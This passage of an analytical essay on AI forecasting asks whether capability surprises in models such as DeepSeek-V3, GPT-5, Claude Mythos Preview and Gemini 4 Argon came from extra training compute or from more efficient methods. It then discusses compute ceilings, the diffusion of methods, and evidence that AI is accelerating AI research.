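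Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, instead compared V3 with his own company's model. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 came close to the performance of American models 7 to 10 months older. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling about 4× a year, and judged V3 to be worse than the American models by about a factor of two on the scaling curve. Given those estimates, he thought it would be perfectly normal for V3 to cost about eight times less than models developed a year earlier, and he called it "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve."

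Amodei had an interest in this conclusion. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and his essay argued for strict controls on chip exports to China, which would be harder to defend if V3 had shown that chips no longer mattered much. He also declined to give Sonnet's exact cost. But he gave enough numbers to test his argument.

Amodei's rate of 4× a year holds up and is, if anything, cautious. Efficiency gains of 3× a year, combined with chips that deliver 1.49 times as much computing per dollar each year, would cut costs by 4.5× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates efficiency gains of 6× a year, which would raise the cut to 9× a year.

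His judgment of V3's quality is more doubtful. V3 scores slightly higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI, 133 to 130, a gap equivalent to 1.9 times the effective compute. The table uses $20–50 million for "a few tens of millions" and shows how much cheaper V3 should have been than Sonnet after 7 to 10 months.

| V3's effective compute relative to Sonnet's | Expected saving at 4× a year | Expected saving at 9× a year | Actual saving |
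|---|---|---|---|
| Half (Amodei's judgment) | 4.5–6.3× | 7–12× | 3.6–9× |
| 1.9 times (ECI) | 1.2–1.7× | 1.9–3.3× | 3.6–9× |

The saving was ordinary or even a little disappointing if Amodei is right about V3's quality, but if V3's ECI score is accurate, the model was probably a few times cheaper to train than the trend implied. The truth may lie in between, because the index leans toward mathematics, where DeepSeek's models are strong, and Claude models tend to do better at programming than their overall scores predict. DeepSeek was also catching up to a level others had already reached, and the median estimate for catch-up progress, 16× a year, implies a 5–10× saving in compute over the same 7 to 10 months.

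Amodei was therefore right that V3 didn't overturn the cost trend, though his description of it as "on-trend at best" seems too harsh. V3 was much more efficient than Meta's models and perhaps somewhat more efficient than Anthropic's models from a year earlier. Nothing in the data supports the idea that it was hundreds of times more efficient.

R1 set off the reaction, but it was less surprising than V3. Its gain over V3 was equivalent to about four times the effective compute, with almost no extra training compute. In September 2024 that would have been a large efficiency surprise. By January 2025, however, OpenAI's o1 had shown that reasoning training worked, and Epoch AI's estimate of the gain for such models was around tenfold. R1's gain was smaller, perhaps because V3 had already learned from an early version of R1. Outsiders had instead misjudged how soon another lab would reproduce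 the method and publish it.

### GPT-5

Each whole-number release in OpenAI's GPT series had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Many people expected the same of GPT-5, which would have required about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The general trend for the largest models implied less, between 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Training it seems to have taken about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a fifth as much as Grok 4. That is one-twentieth of what people would have expected from the name, and less than OpenAI had used for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this estimate, but its prices support it. It charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 and $150 for GPT-4.5. Profit margins can explain some of this 15-fold gap, but GPT-5 was very likely the smaller model.

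Epoch AI explained the choice in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (September 2025). Labs had recently learned that reasoning training could replace a great deal of pretraining. At the time, an extra operation spent on reinforcement learning improved a model more than one spent on pretraining. To use reinforcement learning on a model the size of GPT-4.5, OpenAI would have needed many more chips, as well as training tasks and experience that it didn't yet have at that scale. Competitors were also releasing models every few weeks, and training a smaller model this way was faster. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had developed the method further and opened new data centers.

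Some users found GPT-5 disappointing. They were partly comparing it with o3, which was less than four months old, rather than GPT-4. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, compared with an hour and a half for o3. That growth rate implies a doubling about every six months, slightly faster than the seven-month doubling METR had measured since 2019.

The rest of the disappointment came from the assumed size of the run. GPT-5's ECI is 150. Starting again from the largest Llama 3.1 model, the expected score for August 2025 would be:

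- 153 at 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the compute the name suggested
- 148 at 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, around the middle of the trend
- 139 at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the compute OpenAI probably used

Someone who believed in the hundredfold run would have concluded that OpenAI's methods were about half as efficient as expected. A forecaster who followed the trend would not have been surprised, because the score was close to the forecast. But the score was 11 points higher than expected for the compute OpenAI probably used, which implies ten times the expected efficiency.

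The tenfold figure is not very reliable, because it again depends on the reference model. If we start from DeepSeek-V3 instead of Llama, the expected score at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is also 153, and GPT-5's efficiency is 0.6 times what one should have expected. The correction for compute is much more reliable than either figure. Replacing 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> with 10<sup>26</sup> raises the estimated efficiency of OpenAI's methods 20-fold, whichever reference model one uses.

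OpenAI's previous model is probably a fairer reference than Meta's or DeepSeek's. The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is equivalent to 28 times the effective compute. GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training, so about 10× was expected from adding it and from the longer answers that come with it. Ordinary progress over five months accounts for another 1.6×. This leaves 1.7×, multiplied by however many times less compute GPT-5 used than GPT-4.5. If it used half as much, the efficiency surprise was a bit over threefold. That would be a good result for OpenAI's methods, contrary to the impression that progress had stalled.

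OpenAI's version numbers are still an unreliable guide to training compute. *Google in the Post-Jeff Dean, Post-Demis Hassabis Era* (2026), an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes how in March 2026 OpenAI finished pretraining a model meant to be GPT-6. OpenAI then reportedly released the gains as GPT-5.5 and restarted GPT-6 on a larger base. A forecaster who estimates compute from a model's name can guess too high or too low, since the lab may choose the name after seeing the results.

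### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at hacking. Epoch AI's review that June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, put the model's ability to exploit software flaws about seven months ahead of trend.

Splitting that lead between compute and efficiency requires converting months into effective compute. If compute normally grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year, so seven months of growth is 15<sup>7/12</sup>, or about 4.9×. If efficiency grows 10× a year instead, it is nearly 10×. This conversion treats hacking skill as rising in step with general capability, which is a big assumption for a single skill.

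Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much compute it used. The trend for the largest training runs was between 1 × 10<sup>27</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in April 2026, but a forecaster couldn't be sure that Anthropic was keeping up with it, since the largest run outsiders knew of was still Grok 4's, at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

The price of Mythos is weak evidence of how much compute its training took. Anthropic charged its partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of its previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.6. If price rose in proportion to active parameters, Mythos had five times as many. Training it on the same number of tokens would then have taken five times as much compute, and increasing the tokens in proportion would have taken 25 times as much. But Anthropic was selling a scarce product to a few selected customers, so it could have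 charged a high price for a model of almost any size.

Every row below fits the seven-month lead.

| Compute relative to what was expected | Efficiency relative to what was expected |
|---|---|
| Half | 9.7× |
| As expected | 4.9× |
| 2.2× | 2.2× |
| 4.9× | As expected |
| 10× | Half |

A forecaster with the uncertainties from the original worked example (0.3 for compute and 0.2 for efficiency) would estimate 3.0× for compute and 1.6× for efficiency. Widening the efficiency uncertainty to 0.55 changes the estimates to 1.4× for compute and 3.4× for efficiency. The scores fit both splits equally well. The high price makes a larger model, and hence a larger role for compute, slightly more likely.

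Anthropic said it hadn't trained Mythos specifically to hack, and that the skill had followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, the lead didn't come from a special dataset of attacks, which would have counted as a narrow gain in efficiency. But a larger training run and a better method can both produce general improvements, so Anthropic's explanation doesn't help separate the two.

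There may have been little surprise to divide between compute and methods. Owen's typical error for a single benchmark task was equivalent to a factor of about eight in compute, which is larger than the 4.9× here. Exploiting a flaw also requires every step in a chain to work, so success rates can jump the way scores on ten-token answers do. Steady improvement in each step could therefore have put Mythos months ahead on finished exploits even if neither its compute nor its methods were unusual. A lead of the same size on a broad index would be much better evidence of a surprise.

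### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, and made it generally available on October 13. Artificial Analysis gave the model 53 points on its Intelligence Index. That score equaled GPT-6 Astra's and was 23 points higher than that of Google's previous model above the smaller Flash class.

Whether that was a surprise depends on the forecast. Epoch AI gave Argon an ECI of 166 in its October newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The trend for frontier models, extrapolated back from November at 14 points a year, was also at 166 on the day of the announcement. A forecast that Google would keep up with the frontier would therefore have been almost exactly right.

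Few people were assuming that by August. Google had fallen behind, its Pro model was months late, and several of its best-known researchers had just left. FutureSearch put Google about 12 months behind the leaders. If Argon had been that far behind, it would have scored around 152. Its actual score implies about 19 times as much effective compute as a forecaster who assumed that gap would have expected. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) went further in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, a SemiAnalysis article, and put the odds of Google reaching the state of the art again at "basically zero". This was partly because Google was selling Anthropic more than a fifth of the TPUs it would ship through the end of 2027, on long contracts, and they thought its cloud business had won the internal contest for chips.

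### What the July announcement was worth

There was public evidence on the other side. On July 22, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors that the company had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for Gemini 4 (*Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). He gave no figure for its size but said that the next generation would need "much larger base models" (The Decoder, *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger*, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, also raised its planned investment for 2026 from about $185 billion to $200 billion.

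A record run isn't very surprising when the largest runs grow fivefold each year. Suppose that in early July a forecaster gave an 80% chance that Google's next flagship would use five times as much compute as its largest model so far, and a 20% chance that it would only match that model. A fivefold increase is 0.70 in powers of ten, so the expected increase was 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56. The announcement makes the fivefold increase nearly certain, which raises the forecast to 0.70, a change of a factor of 1.4, or 1.5 ECI points. If the forecaster also takes "much larger" to mean tenfold instead of fivefold, the total change is a factor of 2.8, or about 5 points.

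So the announcement should have moved expectations by a few points, and less for someone who discounted it. The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* reports that Pichai was answering analysts who had pressed him about delays, so he had every reason to sound confident. The extra investment is even weaker evidence about one training run, because it was an 8% increase shared between Google's products, its cloud customers and its research.

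The release date was more surprising than the score. Two weeks after the announcement, FutureSearch gave a median date of June 15, 2027 for Gemini 4's general availability, with an 80% interval that began in March 2027. It reasoned that pretraining had begun in late July, that runs of this size take at least a hundred days, and that later training takes months more. Allowing for the possibility that Google would finish an intermediate version while the run continued barely changed the median. Argon arrived eight months before the June 15 date.

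Only 70 days passed between Pichai's remarks and the announcement of Argon, which casts doubt on how much of the July run went into the model. If Google began pretraining in mid-July and needed a month for reinforcement learning and testing, it had about 45 days to pretrain, enough for less than half the compute of a hundred-day run on the same chips. Google may have started earlier than outsiders assumed, used a larger cluster, or built Argon from a partly finished or separate run. Pichai didn't name Argon in his remarks. An analyst who treats it as the product of the "most ambitious" run could overestimate its compute by a factor of two or more, and would then underestimate the efficiency of Google's methods by the same factor.

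Argon's scores by subject also look more like the result of better reinforcement learning than of a huge pretraining run. A larger base model usually remembers more facts, but Artificial Analysis found that Argon answered 50% of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, 5 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 13 lower than GPT-6 Astra. Its gains came mostly from agentic work, where its score on one set of computer tasks rose from about 4% to 57%, and from inventing fewer answers. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that has learned to admit ignorance also makes fewer lucky guesses, which lowers its score on the factual test.

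### Google's explanations of its own progress

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses whether AI is speeding up the company's research, and its first finding is that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration". Google's internal capability index had been rising steadily by about 0.1 points a month. Argon scored about 3.3, above that trend, compared with about 2.9 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google, which has better information about Argon than anyone else, credited the difference to more compute and more organizational investment.

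The 0.4-point gap between Argon and 3.8 Flash equals four months of growth. Google released 3.8 Flash after July 21, so ordinary progress through the end of September would explain some of the gap, but at most 0.2 points. If Flash was on trend, Argon was two to four months ahead of the trend. At the usual growth of 15× a year, that is 1.6 to 2.5 times as much effective compute. Flash models are also smaller by design, so a flagship should beat them even if the trend hasn't changed.

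Even if Google's explanation is accurate, it doesn't specify how much of the gain came from "more compute" and how much from "organizational investment." The latter presumably means more people and attention for the project, which counts as efficiency rather than compute.

Other Google executives have described the same period differently. According to *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, a Chinese summary by 龙 of an interview with Pichai, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told DeepMind researchers that one of Argon's main innovations was relying more on models to help develop models. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 29, 2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over DeepMind in August, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. By this he meant that AI systems help scientists design, train and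 debug their successors.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. The safety report covers development up to Argon, while Kavukcuoglu spoke after Google had released three more Gemini 4 models. In the interview, Pichai said that engineers had to reverse about a third fewer code changes in the four weeks after they began using Argon. That improvement can't have helped to build Argon, but it could have helped with the models that followed. AI could also be a "major factor" even if there was "no significant acceleration". If progress were getting harder for human researchers and AI assistance made up the shortfall, the index would keep rising at the same rate while AI did a growing share of the work.

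Both men had reasons to say what they did. If the safety report had found that AI research was accelerating, it would have raised the question of whether Google should take stronger precautions. An executive trying to show that his lab has caught up gains from saying that its models now improve one another. In the same interview, Kavukcuoglu also credited Google's own chips and data centers with keeping it competitive, according to 羅's report for a Taiwanese news site, *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (2026). His account therefore includes compute too.

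AI assistance contributes through compute and efficiency, so it isn't a separate third cause. A better training recipe found with a model's help counts as an efficiency gain, while model-written software that keeps the chips busier counts as a compute gain, because the same cluster performs more operations. Kavukcuoglu's statement is about who or what did the research, and it is compatible with any split between the two. It is more relevant to the expected rate of improvement. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* found no particular reason to expect algorithmic progress to accelerate, and added that faster progress would probably encourage labs to use more compute as well. If AI assistance has begun to matter as much as Kavukcuoglu suggests, that baseline is too low, and the forecast should already include part of what looks like an efficiency surprise.

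A developer's statement is good evidence that some cause was present. Google knows whether Argon's training run was larger than the last one, and a false statement about it to regulators or investors would be risky. Such statements are much weaker evidence of how large each cause was, and they can't establish how surprised anyone else should have been, because that depends on forecasts the developer didn't make. For instance, Pichai says the cloud business constantly gives up short-term revenue so that DeepMind has enough compute. This contradicts Kan and colleagues on where the chips went and suggests that people who followed their reasoning underestimated Google's compute, but it doesn't show by how much.

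To work out most of how much of the surprise about Argon was about compute and how much was about capability per unit of compute, we would need to know Argon's training compute relative to its predecessor's and the score that the predecessor's recipe would have reached with Argon's compute. Google could estimate that score from small training runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. DeepSeek published enough to work out the relative training compute for V3, which is why outsiders could test Amodei's argument but still can't test Google's.

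| Release | Compute: expected and used | Capability: expected and achieved | Likely split | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP expected from V2; 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> used | ECI of 120–125 expected from Llama 3.1; 133 achieved | Compute 1.2×; efficiency 6–17× against Llama, perhaps 1–5× against Claude | Compute is firm; the size of the efficiency surprise is not |
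| DeepSeek-R1 | V3's compute plus a little reinforcement learning; about 2% more used | About ten times V3's effective compute expected for a reasoning model; four times achieved | Almost no compute surprise; no positive efficiency surprise for anyone who had seen o1 | Fairly firm on compute; the expected gain is rough |
| GPT-5 | 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> expected from the name, 4–11 × 10<sup>26</sup> from the trend; about 10<sup>26</sup> used | ECI of 139 (from Llama) or 153 (from V3) expected at that compute; 150 achieved | Compute 4–20 times lower than expected; efficiency 0.6–10×, probably above 1 | Direction of the compute surprise is firm; efficiency is weak |
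| Claude Mythos Preview | 1–4 × 10<sup>27</sup> if on the frontier trend; not disclosed | Seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws | About 4.9× in total, in any proportion | Very weak, and based on one skill |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google's largest run expected after July; not disclosed | ECI of 166 expected from the industry trend; 166 achieved, two to four months above Google's own trend | 1.6–2.5× in total against Google's trend; Google credits both causes | Very weak; the total depends on whose forecast one uses |

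## What each kind of surprise implies for forecasts

A training run five times as large as expected, or methods five times as efficient, could explain Claude Mythos Preview's lead. Both would produce the same score, but they imply different forecasts for later models. A lab that has already spent more on compute may be less able to increase its spending later, while a better method still helps after growth in compute slows.

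### Garfinkel's pessimistic reading

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.5 months. Many readers concluded that very capable systems would arrive sooner than they had thought. Ben Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, argued that the opposite conclusion was at least as natural:

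1. People already know roughly how capable AI systems have become.
2. Growth in compute was one of the main causes of that progress.
3. Compute grew faster than people had thought.
4. So each unit of compute bought less progress than they had thought.
5. Faster growth in compute is also harder to sustain, because it runs into financial and physical limits sooner.
6. So, unless something else changes, progress should slow fairly soon, and AI will be less capable at that point than people had expected.

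Suppose a capability index rose 22 points while people believed that compute had grown tenfold. If they assumed that each tenfold increase in compute adds 11 points, they would attribute half the gain to compute and half to better methods. Suppose they then learn that compute grew a hundredfold. If they keep the 11-point estimate, compute accounts for all 22 points, so methods contributed nothing and progress will stop when compute stops growing. If they instead still attribute 11 points to methods, each tenfold increase in compute adds only 5.5 points, and future increases will add half as much as they expected.

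Garfinkel considered this the default reading because people in other fields usually worry when research costs rise quickly. For instance, drug companies have spent exponentially more on research without discovering drugs any faster. Anyone who wants to treat AI differently should explain why.

The argument applies when a positive surprise about compute comes with an equal negative surprise about efficiency. Garfinkel's readers already knew what AI could do, so when they learned that it had taken more compute than they thought, they also learned that each unit of compute had achieved less. Brundage's Atari forecast had the same pattern. If a model instead beats its forecast because the developer used four times the expected compute at the expected efficiency, nobody has overestimated the returns on compute, so step 4 fails and only the worry about sustainability remains.

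Events since then have supported step 5 better than step 6. Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs slowed from about tenfold a year to four- or fivefold, but GPT-3 and GPT-4 came after that slowdown, and few people found them underwhelming. Fivefold growth is still very fast, so the argument won't be fully tested until compute grows much more slowly than it does now.

### Two replies

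One reply is that people may have underrated what AI could already do, which would undermine step 1. If capability is the product of compute and algorithms, learning that compute was ten times higher implies that algorithms were ten times worse only if capability is known for certain. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 0.2 for efficiency and 0.15 for the error in measuring effective compute from test scores. A forecaster with those uncertainties who learns that compute was a power of ten higher should lower their estimate of efficiency by 0.64 powers of ten and raise their estimate of effective compute by 0.36. Most of the correction still falls on efficiency, as Garfinkel thought it should. The reply is stronger for abilities that are hard to measure than for games with a rating.

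Another reply is that some goals depend on the total amount of compute. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, considered how much compute it would take to simulate a human brain for the 18 years of a childhood. An AI with that much compute, and with data and learning methods as good as a brain's, should be able to learn roughly as wide a range of tasks as an 18-year-old can. Someone forecasting when AI will reach this goal would predict an earlier date on learning that compute is growing quickly, however much capability each unit of compute has produced so far.

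Carey's median estimate for the brain is 5.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, very close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Grok 4 couldn't learn everything an eighteen-year-old can, so either Carey's estimate is too low or Grok 4's methods are less efficient than a brain's. The estimates Carey collected range from 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> to 5.7 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP, so wide a range that a fourfold surprise in one training run hardly changes the forecast date. Garfinkel anticipated this reply in a footnote, where he accepted that faster growth might bring such a threshold forward from ten years away to five, but denied that it makes the threshold more likely to exist.

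### A near threshold and a far one

A simple projection shows when the source of a surprise matters. It measures all quantities in powers of ten, with zero set at the effective compute a forecaster expects a lab's next model to have. The model comes out at 0.6, or four times the expected effective compute. After that, compute grows by 0.65 a year (about 4.5×) until it reaches a ceiling 1.5 above the expected level, and efficiency grows by 0.45 a year (about 2.8×) without a ceiling.

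Some commercially useful skill might require effective compute to reach a threshold of 1.5. Without the surprise, the lab reaches it in 1.5 / (0.65 + 0.45) = 1.36 years. With the surprise, only 0.9 remains, which takes 0.82 years. This time is the same whether the extra 0.6 came from compute or efficiency, because compute is still below its ceiling when the lab reaches the threshold.

However, compute stops at its ceiling of 1.5 before the lab reaches a threshold at 3.45, so efficiency must supply the other 1.95, which takes 1.95 / 0.45 = 4.33 years. With a compute surprise, the lab reaches the ceiling after 1.4 years instead of 2.3, but efficiency must still supply 1.95, so the wait is still 4.33 years. A lasting efficiency surprise supplies 0.6 of the 1.95 at once, which leaves 1.35 and cuts the wait to 3.0 years.

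| Case | Threshold at 1.5 | Threshold at 3.45 |
|---|---|---|
| No surprise | 1.36 years | 4.33 years |
| Compute 0.6 higher, same ceiling | 0.82 years | 4.33 years |
| Efficiency 0.6 higher, and it lasts | 0.82 years | 3.00 years |
| Compute 0.6 higher, ceiling also 0.6 higher | 0.82 years | 3.00 years |

In the last row, compute can rise to 2.1, so efficiency again has to supply only 1.35, and the two kinds of surprise give identical forecasts at every date. The long-range forecast after a compute surprise therefore depends on whether the heavy spending means that the ceiling on compute is higher or only that compute will reach the same ceiling sooner. A forecaster who thinks these two cases are equally likely should expect the far threshold in about 3.7 years, the average of 3.0 and 4.33.

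The implication for forecasts depends partly on where the extra operations came from. If the lab trained for longer, or took chips away from its customers, it probably used up some of the room for further growth in compute. If growing revenue persuaded investors to pay for a new data center, compute can probably grow further than the forecaster assumed. Google's statement that "more compute" helped Gemini 4 Argon doesn't settle this, since the chips could have come from new construction or from its cloud business.

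### What sets the ceiling

In 2018, Carey considered how money would limit the growth in compute. Experiment costs were rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. A technology company with a $20 billion research budget could therefore keep up for about four years. The US government could keep up for five or six years if it spent 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, on one experiment. Specialized chips might add another three or four years.

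Costs rose more slowly than that, and the limit on spending also rose. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, more than double Amazon's research budget when Carey wrote. Companies had come to expect enough revenue from AI to justify spending far beyond the budgets of 2018. A forecaster who treated those budgets as fixed would have concluded that each large training run brought spending closer to its limit, when it was partly a sign that budgets would grow.

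That can't go on indefinitely. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so producing compute much faster would require dramatic economic changes. Chip production is growing only 2.5× a year, and labs can keep outpacing it only by taking a larger share of the chips. They still have some room to do this, because most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Once they can't increase their share further, their compute growth could fall to the rate of chip production, about 0.40 orders of magnitude a year.

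Power also limits compute growth, but money is the limit to watch first. Epoch AI concluded in an earlier analysis of bottlenecks that compute can probably keep growing at its historical rate until at least 2030 if investors pay for the infrastructure.

Labs have also increased compute by training for longer, and here the limit is unusually easy to calculate. A lab that starts a run later can use better chips and better methods. If chips improve 1.35× a year per dollar and methods 3×, each month of delay makes the run more productive. Suppose the lab fixes its chips and methods when the run starts and must finish by a certain date. A run lasting T years then yields effective compute proportional to

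T × (1.35 × 3)<sup>−T</sup>

This is highest when T = 1 / ln(4.05) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A run that started earlier would spend too much of its time on outdated methods. Epoch AI gives the same figure, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. It estimates that frontier runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. However, its growth rates of 1.4× a year for training time and about 5× a year for compute imply a share of only about a fifth on a logarithmic scale. If run length stopped growing and nothing else made up for it, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year. Labs could avoid some of that slowdown by adding chips faster or by training across several data centers.

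The formula also shows that faster progress in methods shortens the longest useful run. If methods improve 6× a year, the longest useful run is 5.7 months, which leaves a third less time for training on the same chips. So if efficiency improves faster than expected, one of the limits on compute falls slightly.

None of these limits is as flat as the ceiling in the projection. If spending stops growing but chip performance per dollar keeps multiplying by 1.49 each year, the ceiling rises by about 0.17 a year. The far threshold then arrives in 2.6 years with the efficiency surprise, and in 3.1 years with the compute surprise or with no surprise. The source of the surprise therefore changes the arrival time by half a year instead of 1.3 years.

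### A one-time gain or a faster rate

The 3.0-year estimate for an efficiency surprise assumes that the lab keeps its gain of 0.6 and that efficiency then grows at the old rate. But the lab may only have found an improvement that it would have found a year later anyway, in which case growth will slow until the old trend catches up, and the far threshold will stay 4.33 years away. Or the surprise may be an early sign that efficiency now grows by 1.05 a year instead of 0.45. The far threshold would then arrive in 1.7 years, before compute reaches its ceiling.

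In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered three plausible explanations for Anthropic's jump in the ECI with Mythos, each with different implications for forecasts. Anthropic could have been catching up, since it had been behind on the index, and a single data point hardly changes the best estimate of a trend. It might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which would bring future capabilities forward but which it couldn't keep doing. If models were instead learning general skills for working independently, the acceleration should continue. Todd doubted a fourth explanation, that AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast.

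To tell a one-time gain from a faster rate, a forecaster can fit a line through the estimated efficiency of successive releases, starting with the surprising one. If n releases are evenly spaced, d years apart, and each estimate has an error of σ, the standard error of the line's slope is

σ / (d × √(n(n² − 1) / 12))

The table shows when the increase in the rate would be twice the standard error, assuming a release every four months. An error of 0.2 would suit a lab that discloses its compute. An error of 0.35 allows for compute estimates that Epoch AI grades as "confident".

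| New rate of efficiency growth (old rate 2.8×) | Releases needed, error 0.2 | Releases needed, error 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 10, over 3 years | 14, over 4.3 years |
| 8× a year | 5, over 1.3 years | 7, over 2 years |
| 11× a year | 4, over 1 year | 6, over 1.7 years |

These numbers are optimistic because they treat the old rate as known exactly. But an error that every estimate shares, such as a wrong utilization figure, doesn't affect the slope.

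Data on a lab's unreleased models can show sooner whether a jump was a single step or the start of a faster trend. METR researchers spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only public models could argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and then returned to its old rate. The internal models rule out that reading and show that Anthropic's recent pace was about 1.9 times its earlier one.

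### Methods spread and clusters don't

A rival can learn another lab's method from a paper, from a former employee, or by training on the outputs of that lab's models, but it can't get a large cluster in any of these ways. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). That gap won't close if everyone's compute grows at the same rate.

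In the projection, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods reaches the near threshold in 2.27 years, 0.91 years after the leader. A compute surprise at the leading lab shortens the leader's time to 0.82 years but doesn't change the rival's, so the gap widens to 1.45 years. If the surprise instead comes from a method that the rival also acquires within a year, the rival gets there in 1.73 years and the gap returns to 0.91 years.

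The source of a surprise affects forecasts of how many developers will have a capability, even when it doesn't affect forecasts of when the first developer will have it. Efficiency surprises matter more than investment surprises for forecasting when a dangerous capability will be widely available.

Some methods help rivals more than leaders, and others help leaders more. Distillation mostly helps developers catch up, while the new designs in DeepSeek-V3, such as its memory-saving form of attention, should also improve the largest models. An improvement that works mainly at large scale may do little for a rival with a small cluster, even if the rival knows exactly how it works.

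### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI systems can propose training methods, write the code and run the experiments. So far, they can do much less to speed up the construction of a data center or a chip factory. If AI has begun to accelerate AI research, the effect should therefore appear mainly as an efficiency surprise that grows from release to release. A compute surprise is more likely to reflect investors' decisions.

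Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing serious risks, depends on this distinction. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the policy's test for "dramatically accelerated progress". Capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs, and a capability score alone can't show its cause.

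METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt so far to separate the two kinds of surprise. According to the summary in Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the reason. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. But the speedup ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4× when models from other labs are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust.

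Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, stresses that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling progress in methods. In the projection above, effective compute grows by 1.10 a year. Doubling that to 2.20 while compute still grows by 0.65 requires efficiency to grow by 1.55, or 3.4 times the old rate. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so their work would have to speed up even more than efficiency growth does. Cotra puts the necessary speedup at around tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff informally report.

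METR's statement about training compute leaves out the compute used for experiments, which can contribute just as much to an efficiency surprise. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a lab whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which progress in methods is proportional to labor<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by that 55% leaves 44% for AI assistance. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

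The efficiency gain is still real, but this affects how long it can last. If better methods depended on a large increase in experiments, they will improve more slowly when growth in research compute slows. For this reason, *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats METR's report as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than Davidson had thought, but as weaker evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute. A roughly twofold speedup without an acceleration in compute rules out the strictest view of compute as a bottleneck, but the bottleneck could still appear later.

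### When compute produces efficiency

The projection let efficiency keep growing after compute stopped. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the opposite assumption, that compute for experiments is what drives progress in methods. In their model, A is algorithmic efficiency, E is experimental compute, and

rate of increase in A ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

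A larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly, and λ describes how much additional experiments help. If E grows steadily, log A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as log E. Training compute and efficiency then rise together, and METR's time horizon grows in proportion to total research compute. If compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon.

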